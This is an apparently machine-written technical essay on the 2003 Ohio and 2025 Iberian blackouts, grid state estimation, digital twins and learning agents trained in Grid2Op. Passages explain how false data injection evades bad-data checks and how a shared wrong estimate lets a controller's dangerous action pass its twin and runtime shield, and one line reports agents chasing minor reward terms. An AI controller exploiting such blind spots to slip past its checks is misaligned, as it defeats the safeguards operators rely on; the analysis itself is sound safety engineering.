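FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled just after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the software failed, and a backup took over automatically. But the transfer copied the alarm program in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* reports that GE, which made the software, and a contractor found the bug only after weeks of searching millions of lines of code.

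Nothing on the screens showed that the alarm program had failed. The chart recorders kept scrolling, with their pens fixed at the last valid reading. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not check with the operators whether alarms were arriving.

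FirstEnergy then lost four 345-kilovolt lines in an hour:

| Line | Time of final trip | Loading at the time | MISO's live model | FirstEnergy's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% of rating | No valid result | Stopped, unnoticed |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% of rating | No valid result | Stopped, unnoticed |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% of emergency rating | First new contingency analysis completed | Stopped; an operator reported the problem a minute later |
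| Sammis–Star | 16:05 | Above 120% of rating | Back in automatic use for about two minutes | Stopped until the next morning |

The first three lines touched trees. Their power moved to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which overheated, sagged and tripped in turn. Sammis–Star tripped without touching anything. Its protection relay divided voltage by current to calculate apparent impedance, which falls sharply during a short circuit. Very high current and low voltage gave the same low value as a distant fault, so the relay, working as designed, disconnected a line that had no fault on it. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

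### What the software failures did and did not cause

The software failures did not disconnect any lines. FirstEnergy's computers also lost automatic generation control for two short periods, but the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them, and all three were within their limits at the time. Just before the first line tripped, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. The N-1 rule protects against single losses, but poor tree clearance was a common cause of all three line failures.

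The failures did deprive operators of warning during the hour when they could still act. Once Harding–Chamberlin had tripped, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because losing Hanna–Juniper would load another line beyond its emergency limit. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, but Hanna–Juniper tripped after 26. Even with every tool working, operators could have met the deadline and still been too late to save Hanna–Juniper, though they would have had another half-hour before Sammis–Star tripped.

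According to the Task Force, changing the output of power stations could not have removed the overloads without cutting off customers. Its simulations indicate that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this and few customer circuits that it could switch off remotely. The 1,500-megawatt figure comes from a model, and the investigators found that earlier regional models had often understated how much reactive power customers drew. Even if the exact figure is wrong, the cut would have had to be large and quick.

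Procedure and communication failed independently of the software. FirstEnergy had its own state estimator, which ran every 30 minutes, but its automatic contingency analysis had had problems since 1995, and nobody consulted it that afternoon. Technical staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. Operators at two desks on opposite sides of a hall kept separate handwritten logs.

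American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly tripped. It called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip from the relay at its end. Both times, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no indication of a problem. He was treating the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was normal. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy still thought the trouble was elsewhere, saying "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

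FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements throughout and sending them to its neighbours. A controller reading breaker positions directly could have detected the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line within seconds, whereas one triggered by alarms would have done nothing. AEP and PJM had good data but still chose an ineffective remedy. They were arranging a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line when it tripped. Investigators later calculated that the cut would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was serving local demand.

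### How state estimation finds a wrong reading

The failure of MISO's estimator was at least visible, because its output showed that the model and the measurements did not match. The errors such a check can catch depend on the method it uses.

Engineers write the measurements as z = Hx + e. Here z is the list of measurements, such as line flows, and x is the list of unknown quantities that determine the state of the grid, usually the size and angle of the voltage at each substation. The matrix H comes from the network model and converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is the measurement error. (This H is not the inertia constant in the frequency formula.) The true equations are nonlinear, so real estimators apply the same logic to a series of linear approximations.

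There are normally more measurements than unknowns, and they never agree exactly. The estimator picks the state x̂ that minimises the sum of squared mismatches, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

R contains the expected error variance of each meter, and the raised T swaps rows and columns. The leftover mismatch, r = z − Hx̂, is called the residual. If the residuals are larger than ordinary meter error could explain, either a reading or the model is wrong.

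In the earlier example, three identical lines carry a total of 210 megawatts to the city. They share the power equally, so the only unknown is the flow per line. There are four meters, one on each line and one on the total, so H is the column (1, 1, 1, 3). If all four are equally accurate, the formula reduces to x̂ = (A + B + C + 3 × total) / 12.

| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C | Total | Estimate per line | Residuals |
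|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings correct | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 | 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Meter B wrong | 70 | 94 | 70 | 210 | 72 | −2, 22, −2, −6 |
| Line C out, but still in the model | 105 | 105 | 0 | 210 | 70 | 35, 35, −70, 0 |
| All readings low in proportion | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts. Dividing each residual in the second row by 2, squaring it and adding the results gives 132. With three more measurements than unknowns, ordinary error would push this sum above 7.8 only one time in twenty. The estimator then adjusts each residual for how strongly its meter affects the estimate. This gives meter B a score of 11.5, while the next highest is 6. Without meter B, the estimate returns to 70 and every residual is zero.

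The third row resembles MISO's problem. The readings are all correct but the model is wrong, so the residuals are huge. Deleting the reading with the worst score does not fix them. Somebody has to find out which line is out, as MISO eventually did by telephone.

### Errors that agree with the model

In the last row of the table, every residual is zero even though every reading is wrong. The check uses the model to compare readings with one another, so it cannot detect wrong readings that together fit a different but possible state of the grid.

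Suppose the readings contain an extra error a = Hc, where c is any change in the state. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, so the new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. A test based on the residual therefore gives the same answer with or without the error, however strict its threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who exploits the configuration of the grid can introduce arbitrary errors into certain parts of the estimated state without being detected. Such an attack evades the methods engineers had developed to detect bad measurements, including several that interact. The result is mathematical and does not establish how easily anyone could do this to a working control room. That depends on how well meters, communications and network data are protected, which is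 a matter for security standards. Accidents can produce errors of the same form, for instance when several readings pass through one wrongly scaled converter.

In the example, the false estimate of 180 megawatts passes the N-1 check, but the real 210 would fail it.

An accurate estimate also does not protect against a wrong limit. On 14 August FirstEnergy's emergency limit for Sammis–Star was 1,310 megavolt-amperes (useful and reactive power combined), while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. FirstEnergy had also assumed a fairly brisk cooling wind when it calculated the summer emergency ratings of many of its lines, but that afternoon the air around Akron was almost still. Checking residuals could not have revealed either problem, because line limits do not appear in z = Hx + e.

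### One estimate behind every safeguard

A shared estimate can defeat an autonomous controller's safeguards just as a shared line limit can. Suppose the controller, its digital twin and its runtime shield all rely on an estimate of 180 megawatts for the city when the true figure is 210. The controller raises the transfer by 20 megawatts to reach the N-1 limit of 200. The twin predicts a total of 200, and the shield calculates that losing a line would leave 100 on each of the others, so it allows the action. The real total is now 230, and losing a line would leave 115 on each. If the meters still read 30 megawatts low, they show 200, as the twin predicted, and the comparison of prediction with measurement, which is meant to test the twin, counts a dangerous action as a success.

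Because of common-cause failures of this kind, the error rates of a controller and its checker can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million decisions. But if once in 10,000 decisions their shared estimate is wrong in a way that makes a dangerous action look safe to both, dangerous actions get through about a hundred times as often. A better controller or checker would barely change that.

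FirstEnergy's backup server was separate hardware, so it protected against the failure of a machine. It didn't protect against a stalled program, because it received an exact copy of that program. A second digital twin running on another computer with the same network data and measurement feed would have the same limitation.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is an independent measurement, from a different instrument that uses a different communication path and preferably has a different owner. Suppose the city has its own meter on its incoming supply, and it correctly reads 210 while the other four readings are consistent with a false total of 180. The five readings are now inconsistent, so the estimator raises an alarm.

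But the standard procedure would then delete the one correct reading. The new estimate is 64.3 megawatts per line, and the city's reading has the worst score, at 11.3, followed by the false total at 8.5. With the city's reading deleted, the estimator would return to 180, which is perfectly consistent with the remaining readings. An independent sensor therefore helps only if disagreement with it stops the controller, or at least prompts someone to investigate.

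Phasor measurement units measure the voltage angles that an ordinary estimator must infer from flows and the network model. In 2003 some regions had tested them, but few control rooms used them. The Task Force recommended research into using them for real-time monitoring. It also recommended satellite-synchronised recorders throughout the grid.

These units are vulnerable to timing errors. On a 60-hertz grid, an error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees (360 × 60 × 0.001), which is enough to make a lightly loaded line appear heavily loaded. The units may also share the transformers that scale down voltage and current for conventional meters, in which case a fault in one transformer corrupts both sets of readings. If all the phasor data go only into the central estimator, every safeguard still depends on that estimator's result.

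Alarms for stale data would have helped in 2003. FirstEnergy's system could have had an alarm for the failure of its own alarm software, but did not. A simple check measures the age of each reading or waits for a regular signal that a program is running. Such a check can mislead, because after the restart at 15:08 the processes were running but producing no alarms. A stronger test sends a harmless, known event through the whole chain every minute and checks, from a separate machine, that it reaches the operator's screen. Even that test shows only that data are arriving, since a miscalibrated meter can send a new but wrong value every second.

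A controller can also take no action when the residuals are large, the data are old or an independent reading doesn't match the estimate. This does little harm in routine work, such as trimming costs on a quiet night, but in an emergency it may be the worst choice. MISO's estimator failed for the second time because a line had tripped, and lines trip more often when the grid is in trouble. A controller that stopped whenever its estimate failed would have done nothing in Ohio that afternoon, when inaction was dangerous.

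A controller that refuses to act therefore needs a fallback that works without the estimate. One candidate is a set of relays that measure local voltage and disconnect some customers when it stays too low. The investigators' modelling suggests that such relays in north-east Ohio might have operated within about three minutes of the Sammis–Star line tripping, and reduced the overloads that spread the cascade. But the relay that tripped the line was also a simple local device, and it helped to start that cascade. Engineers would have to test the fallback under overload and low voltage as carefully as they test the controller.

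The Task Force also wanted independent experts to test and certify control-room software every year. These tests would catch missing links and weak backups like those found at MISO and FirstEnergy, but would be less likely to catch a bug that, according to Electricity Forum, had never appeared before the day of the blackout.

### Local networks with few measurements

All these defences depend on having spare measurements to compare. High-voltage transmission grids usually have them, but local distribution networks, which carry power from substations to homes and businesses, often do not. Many have live meters at the main substation but few or none along the streets beyond it.

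If the three-line example had only the meter on the total, the residual would not reveal that line C is out of service but still in the model. The meter would read 210 megawatts and the model would estimate 70 per line, while the two lines in service carried 105 each. The same error produced a residual of 70 megawatts with four meters, but a single meter's reading has nothing to be compared with, so the residual is always zero.

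Engineers fill such gaps with "pseudo-measurements", which are estimates of customers' current electricity use based on past consumption, the season and the time of day. These let the estimator produce a complete set of voltages and flows, which a twin can display just as it displays measured values. But the residuals then show how far the forecasts differ from the few measurements available, so a neighbourhood where residents have bought many electric cars since the forecast was made may look normal until a transformer overheats.

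Household smart meters only partly close the gap. They typically record energy use in blocks of 15 or 30 minutes, and many utilities collect the readings hours later. Utilities can use these readings to correct a model's record of which homes are on which circuit, or to find a transformer that regularly runs hot. But the readings arrive too late for a controller that must respond within minutes, and a half-hour average can hide a short overload or a dip in voltage.

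Rooftop solar makes the missing measurements matter to the whole grid. Suppose the only meter on a street circuit reads 300 kilowatts. The homes may be using 300 with no solar generation, or using 500 while their panels supply 200. In the second case, a voltage disturbance that trips the inverters suddenly adds 200 kilowatts of demand. Across 5,000 similar circuits, that adds 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Rooftop solar that the system operator could not observe was one of the complications in Spain's 2025 blackout.

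Engineers can map these weak points before they let software act. They remove each measurement from H in turn and check whether the rest still determine the state. If not, the removed measurement is called critical. Its residual is always zero, so the bad-data test can never find an error in it. On a circuit with a single live meter, that meter is critical, and a controller acting there could not tell from the estimate that the reading was wrong.

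## The 2025 Iberian blackout: facts a grid model would have needed

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power less than 90 seconds after the first generators tripped. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. Power plants in Spain disconnected while the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was still below its permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts, just as the first lines to fail in Ohio in 2003 were carrying less than their limits. A live model with perfect measurements and the official limits would have shown no violation until about three seconds before the grid separated from France.

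ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel had 49 members from system operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its two leaders came from unaffected companies in Austria and Hungary. Its final report, published on 20 March 2026, attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors and calls it the first of its kind, because earlier European blackouts had not involved a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose.

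### Two oscillations and what stopped them

On the morning of the blackout, a typical one for spring, Spain was exporting up to 5,000 megawatts, according to Modern Power Systems, and wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, generated about 70 per cent of its electricity. Only ten conventional power stations were providing adjustable voltage support, and few of them were in the south-west. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a briefing on the panel's earlier factual report, says that another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning the Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica, assessed the grid's security and concluded that the grid did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

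Voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power began swinging 0.63 times a second and continued for about five minutes. Investigators traced this to the controls of an unnamed wind or solar plant. Engineers call it a forced oscillation because one device keeps driving it. A slower swing, 0.21 times a second, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. Generators in Iberia were swinging against those in eastern Europe, in a natural oscillation like the one in western North America in 1996.

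Spanish and French operators responded with an agreed protocol. They reconnected ten lines to strengthen the network and reduced exports to France by cutting the output of plants in southern Spain. They also switched the direct-current link to France to a fixed power flow. Because voltage dipped during the swings, they disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so lower voltage.

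The oscillations stopped, but every measure except the change to the direct-current link also raised voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which changes little, and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current, so a lightly loaded line supplies more than it consumes. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power on this scale) and consumes 100 when heavily loaded, a net consumption of 40. If its current falls by 30 per cent, its consumption falls to 0.7² × 100 = 49, and it supplies a net 11. Reducing exports and spreading the remaining flow over ten more lines had this effect across Spain.

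By 12:32 voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, within the permitted range. ENTSO-E regards the damping measures as successful. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) argues that they treated symptoms, since oscillations kept returning that morning, and calculates a damping ratio close to zero while the oscillations lasted. EPRI is a non-profit research institute in the United States, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

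The damping figure is weak evidence against the operators, because a device that keeps driving an oscillation at a constant size produces a measured damping of about zero, however well the rest of the grid damps natural oscillations. A better argument from EPRI is that operators can damp a natural oscillation by changing flows and reconnecting lines, but usually have to find and remove the source of a forced one to stop it. Software that responded to all oscillations in the same way would repeat the mistake of treating a forced oscillation as a natural one, and would do so faster.

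### The last 90 seconds

Voltage began to rise again at 12:32:00. The times and amounts below come from Bialek and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units trip or reduce output | 208 MW |
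| Same period | Local networks draw more power from the transmission grid | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind, solar and solar-thermal plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar and solar-thermal plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | |
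| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency | |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, completing the separation | |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds. Portugal had lost no generation by 12:33:18, but it was on the same grid as Spain and blacked out too.

The direct-current link kept exporting power from Spain while Spain was running short, because the operators had fixed its flow to deal with the oscillations. A model with the link in its usual mode, in which it behaves like an alternating-current line, would have shown the flow adjusting as Spanish plants tripped.

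The separation from France protected the rest of Europe. Relays on the alternating-current lines detected that the two sides had fallen out of step and disconnected the lines. Only a small area of southern France near the border lost power, and only briefly.

### How each disconnection raised the voltage

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, meaning a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so the plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. EPRI gives the range of power factors as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it generates (the tangent of the angle whose cosine is 0.98). The 500-megawatt fall in output after 12:32:00 could therefore have removed up to 100 megavars of absorption, and the three large losses up to another 400.

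A plant that trips also stops sending power along the lines that carried it, so those lines consume less reactive power too. Both effects raise voltage at nearby plants, and if one of those trips, the process repeats.

Such a chain dies out or grows depending on how many plants are close to tripping. Suppose losing 100 megavars of absorption raises the local voltage by 4 kilovolts. If each extra kilovolt trips plants that together absorb 15 megavars, a rise of 1 kilovolt causes another 0.6, then 0.36, and the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 kilovolts. If each extra kilovolt trips plants that together absorb 30 megavars, the first kilovolt causes another 1.2, then 1.44, and each further rise is larger than the last.

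This example uses invented figures, but it illustrates why protection settings matter so much. If a model assumes that every plant stays connected up to 435 kilovolts, no plant in the model will trip at 425 kilovolts, or if the voltage then rises by 1 kilovolt. The real grid could be close to a runaway at the same voltage.

### What a model built from the rules would have had wrong

When presenting its report on the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that it had assumed in its planning calculations for 28 April, as on any other day, that every generating unit met the technical requirements.

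The panel's findings suggest what a digital twin would have got wrong if engineers had built it from grid rules and the data that plant owners declared, although the panel did not assess a digital twin.

The twin would have kept too many plants connected. The rules required generators to stay connected at up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, the panel found that some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass.

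The Granada transformer tripped with only 417.9 kilovolts on its transmission side, and a wrong relay setting may not fully explain why. Many Spanish wind and solar plants share a private substation that connects them to the 400-kilovolt grid through a 220-kilovolt network. Transformers adjust the voltage between the two levels with mechanical tap changers, which wait before moving to limit wear. EPRI found voltage rises of more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, probably too fast for the tap changers to follow. It concluded that the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side most likely became too high while the 400-kilovolt side was still within its limit. To predict the trip, a model would need to include the private network, each tap changer's position and delay, and the relay setting.

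A grid model that assumed conventional plants met their reactive-power targets would have overestimated how much they could hold voltage down, because several large ones met theirs less than 75 per cent of the time. The Spanish government's investigation found that some units even produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it, Balkan Green Energy News reports.

Even a record of full compliance would not have let a model predict whether a plant would respond during the final voltage rise, which lasted less than a minute and a half. EPRI explains that Spain judged this service on five-minute samples and accepted a plant that met the requirement in 75 per cent of them each hour. A plant could therefore miss three of the twelve samples, or 15 minutes' worth, and still pass.

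System operators could see little of the rooftop solar on their networks. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems tripped as transmission voltage rose. Their loss probably accounts for part of the 317-megawatt increase in demand on local networks. Another part came from appliances that draw more power at higher voltage. The investigators could not separate the two effects exactly, so a model could have matched the total by overestimating one and underestimating the other, then predicted the wrong response to the next voltage rise.

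A grid model would also have needed the speed at which large plants changed their output. Spain had no uniform limit on this speed, and EPRI describes wind and solar plants cutting production quickly when electricity prices turned negative. When a plant runs at a fixed power factor, such a cut changes voltage within seconds. A twin using an hourly generation schedule would have the correct energy for each hour but would not reproduce the voltage change.

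A model built from the rules would still have had some important facts right. The fixed power factor, the wide voltage range and the small number of conventional plants in the south-west were known in advance, and together they pointed to a grid with little control over rising voltage. EPRI found that voltage reacted unusually strongly to changes in generation and exports and to the operators' own switching. A twin running alongside the grid that morning could also have used measurements to calculate how many kilovolts each action added, and warned that the figure was growing.

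Such a twin could also have given operators a live display of the difference between the reactive power the system required and the amount generators were supplying. pv magazine reports that they had no such display. Calculating the difference requires no machine learning. Displaying it would have exposed the false assumption about conventional plants, but not the wrong protection settings.

The effects of these settings had appeared before the blackout. EPRI notes that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers in Spain over the previous few years. The panel recommends that system operators investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation and correct faulty settings. Each trip is also a chance to test whether a digital twin predicts the disconnection.

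Spain has since changed its rules to let wind and solar plants adjust reactive power in response to voltage, but a model that assumed they all do so could be wrong again. In October 2025 Red Eléctrica (2025) had 168 applications for the new service, 125 of them from weather-dependent renewable plants. Only 24 of those were ready to begin tests. The others had said they could not follow voltage instructions or were still completing their documents.

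### What simulations showed afterwards

The panel used simulations to test what would have prevented the collapse. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report as finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia.

The second result contradicts the common early explanation that Spain had too few spinning generators to steady its frequency. The Spanish plants were tripping because of voltage, and as they disconnected, the forces that hold generators in step weakened too quickly for extra spinning mass to help. Spain's reported inertia also casts doubt on that explanation, since NREL, a United States national laboratory, gives it as 2.3 seconds, above the European minimum of 2.

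Evidence from Portugal gives some support to the simulations' finding on reactive power. Wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt help control voltage there, and Bialek attributes the absence of voltage problems in Portugal before the collapse to differences like this one. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Portugal also had a lower voltage limit and a different mix of plants than Spain, but the two countries had similar weather that day and were connected to the same grid.

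The exact results are more trustworthy the more closely the simulations reproduced the recordings. For the 1996 blackout, Kosterev and colleagues published simulated and recorded damping side by side. Neither the panel's briefing nor Power Magazine's account gives a comparable measure for Iberia. The direction of the two findings is physically plausible, but without such a comparison they cannot establish how many extra megavars would have been enough.

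Missing data limited how closely any grid model could match the event. ENTSO-E had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generation companies, and some information was still missing when the factual report appeared. In that report, the panel estimated the third loss of generation at about 930 megawatts, but the fall in frequency implied more than 1,100. The panel never established what caused most of the trips in the second when that loss occurred. EPRI reports that high-resolution recordings were unavailable for many of the devices that tripped early, and that some of the slower control-room readings conflicted. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

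These gaps matter more for a digital twin than for an investigation. Investigators can enter each trip into a simulation at the time it happened and study its effect on voltage without knowing its cause. A twin has to predict the trip, which requires knowing the cause. A simulation that replays the recorded trips can therefore match the whole voltage curve without showing that the same model would have predicted the blackout.

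Other reconstructions support the general mechanism. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade on the IEEE 39-bus system, a small standard test network, to examine how the documented factors worked together. Its model combines equations for how generators and controls change over time with equations for the flows between them. The simulation shows that these factors are enough to produce such a collapse, but it cannot show that they contributed in the same proportions in Spain, because the test network does not include the Granada transformer or the real settings near Badajoz.

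Engineers at Comillas, a university in Madrid, had access to unpublished data from Endesa and Iberdrola, while EPRI used phasor measurements that Iberdrola supplied from 74 points on the Spanish grid. Red Eléctrica, which had its own records, says in *El Expert Panel europeo confirma la secuencia de hechos recogida* (2025) that the sequence of events in the European panel's factual report matches the one it had published in June. Organisations with opposing interests and different data agree that overvoltage drove the collapse, which makes that conclusion more credible than any one simulation could.

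They agree less about why voltage rose. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España says the panel blames ineffective voltage control without examining what caused the rise. The panel does identify falling output and lightly loaded lines as contributors, but the reasons for some of the first trips remain unknown.

### The dispute between the system operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica blames conventional plants that did not absorb the reactive power required of them. It says that its own reactors and capacitors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous adjustment that those plants were supposed to provide.

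Endesa, which owns many of Spain's conventional plants, says the core problem was the rule that kept renewable plants at a fixed power factor. The review it commissioned with Iberdrola also raises questions about the decisions of Red Eléctrica, the system operator. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of any day in 2025, and that it was unclear whether Red Eléctrica had met its own published minimum. That morning, operators also carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage.

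The panel's findings support part of each case. Some conventional plants provided less voltage support than required, and some generators tripped below the voltage limits they were supposed to withstand. Red Eléctrica could not have seen either problem in a generation schedule. But the company also planned as if voltage support were certain, even though the rules allowed plants not to provide it for a quarter of each hour and set no penalty for failing to provide it. Renewable plants that ran at a fixed power factor were following Spanish regulations.

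The panel was careful not to assign legal responsibility. Its members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, CNMC, but no one from the generating companies. EPRI, which was working for two of those companies, says it offers no opinion on liability. In April 2026 CNMC opened investigations into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches and into the large power companies for alleged "serious" ones. Bialek, writing in August, reported no results from these investigations.

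### Automatic reactors

The case for more automation is strong. At 12:32 Spain had connected only about 58 per cent of its shunt-reactor capacity. The rest could have lowered voltage, but operators had to decide to connect it and then switch it in by hand, and they did not have time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly. The panel recommends automatic control of reactors in Spain too.

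That would be bounded autonomy with a fixed rule, and the recommendations that Power Magazine lists don't include a learned controller. A reactor set to switch on at 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe, would not have switched on at Granada before the transformer tripped at 417.9. A lower threshold would act sooner but might connect reactors during an oscillation, when the voltage is only briefly high. The slower swing on 28 April took almost five seconds, so a relay could wait ten seconds to avoid reacting to it. At the rate EPRI recorded, 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, the voltage would rise by 5 kilovolts during that wait.

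The relay would also have to act early. Iberia began to lose synchronism only three seconds after the Badajoz plants tripped at 12:33:16, so a ten-second delay starting then would be too long. Engineers could instead make the relay respond to how fast the voltage is rising. Enlit World reports that the panel similarly wants system operators to plan reserves and set alarms for rapid voltage slopes.

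Training a controller in the rule-based twin would not have solved this problem, because plants in that twin stay connected up to 435 kilovolts and the controller could have learned that operating at 430 was safe. If its score rewarded only damping oscillations, the score would also have favored reconnecting lines and cutting exports, which is what the human operators did. The controller's speed could have made matters worse. Software could carry out a hundred switching actions far faster than people did, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace the control room's security analysis, which typically runs every five or ten minutes.

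### A defence plan that worked as designed

Spain and Portugal also had automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too far. These schemes started between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22. The panel found that they met the applicable requirements, but the grid still collapsed.

The relays responded to a real drop in frequency, which resulted from plants tripping on high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduced the power shortage but worsened the overvoltage, because it removed motors and other equipment that absorbed reactive power and lightened the load on the lines. In areas with a lot of rooftop solar, load shedding can also disconnect generation that the grid needs. The panel suggests blocking the disconnection of any circuit that is sending power back to the grid.

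Bialek reports that blocking the relays would not have prevented the blackout, and the grid was already losing synchronism by the time they acted. They were the wrong response to this event, and a better one would have had to begin earlier.

An engineer testing these relays would have lowered the frequency and checked that they disconnected the right amount of demand at the right moment. The relays would have passed, and on 28 April they did disconnect demand as intended. A digital twin could have repeated the test with many different shortages of generation and produced the same result. Finding the weakness would have required simulating a cascade that began with high voltage, a type of event that had never caused a European blackout.

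The same problem affects any controller whose fallback is an existing defence plan. Relays that shed demand when voltage is low might have helped around Cleveland in 2003, but in Spain the voltage was already too high. A fallback that measures only frequency cannot distinguish an ordinary shortage of generation from one caused by overvoltage. The panel therefore recommends defence plans that also detect rapid voltage changes and act before the frequency relays do.

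## Learning agents trained on simulated grids

Researchers train and compare learned grid controllers in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes how RTE, the French transmission system operator, set up a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants write a program, called an agent, to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks. The competitions use an open-source simulator, Grid2Op. The latest one took place in 2026.

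The simulated grids are mostly standard test networks. They are not updated with live measurements from a real grid, so they are not digital twins. Tests on them can show whether a controller works in the model, but not whether the model matches a real grid.

### How a grid agent is built

An agent makes one decision per step of simulated time, usually five minutes according to the Grid2Op documentation. At each step, the agent receives observations and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new flows. The agent then receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. Over many steps, training gradually changes the agent so that it favours actions that lead to a high total reward.

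The observations can include the load on each line, the output of each generator, customers' demand, the layout of each substation and the dates of planned maintenance. The agent can act in several ways:

- Reconfigure a substation. Lines, generators and customers connect there to metal bars called busbars, and moving some of them to a second, separate bar changes the paths that power can take.
- Disconnect or reconnect a line.
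- Redispatch generators, which means raising the output of some and lowering that of others.
- Curtail wind or solar plants.
- Charge or discharge batteries.

Most research focuses on switching substations and lines because it costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch and curtailment cost money. Switching is difficult because there are so many choices. If ten pieces of equipment meet at a substation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide them between two busbars, or 512 after discarding mirror images. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 203 actions on a grid with 14 substations, which gives more than eight million sequences of three actions. The 118-substation grid used in 2022 has over 70,000 switching actions, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025).

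The reward determines what the agent learns to do. Zetto and colleagues compared six reward formulas, including R = e^(−u − 0.5n), where n is the number of disconnected lines and u is a penalty for heavy loading. When every line is within its limit, u is the highest loading minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. When some lines are overloaded, u is the sum of (loading − 0.5) over those lines.

In the three-line example, each line has a limit of 100 megawatts and carries 70, so the penalty u is 0.2 and the reward is e^(−0.2) = 0.82. If one line fails, the other two carry 105 megawatts each. Then u rises to 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, n is 1, and the reward falls to e^(−1.6) = 0.20. An agent trained on this reward learns to keep lines connected and lightly loaded.

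A much simpler reward formula worked better. It gives 1 for every step the grid survives and 0 for failure. Zetto and colleagues suggest that detailed rewards lead the agent to pursue minor goals instead of the main one.

An episode ends in a simulated blackout if any customer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the flow equations have no solution. In the 2026 competition, a line trips once it has been overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds twice the limit (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*). The rules also allow only one substation change and one line operation per region at each step, and lock equipment for three steps after use.

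Few agents rely on what they have learned for every decision. Since 2019 the successful ones have followed a fixed rule, written by a person, to do nothing until some line's loading passes a threshold, such as 98 per cent. On a quiet day no line passes the threshold, so the agent never uses its learned policy.

### Winners of the competitions, 2019 to 2023

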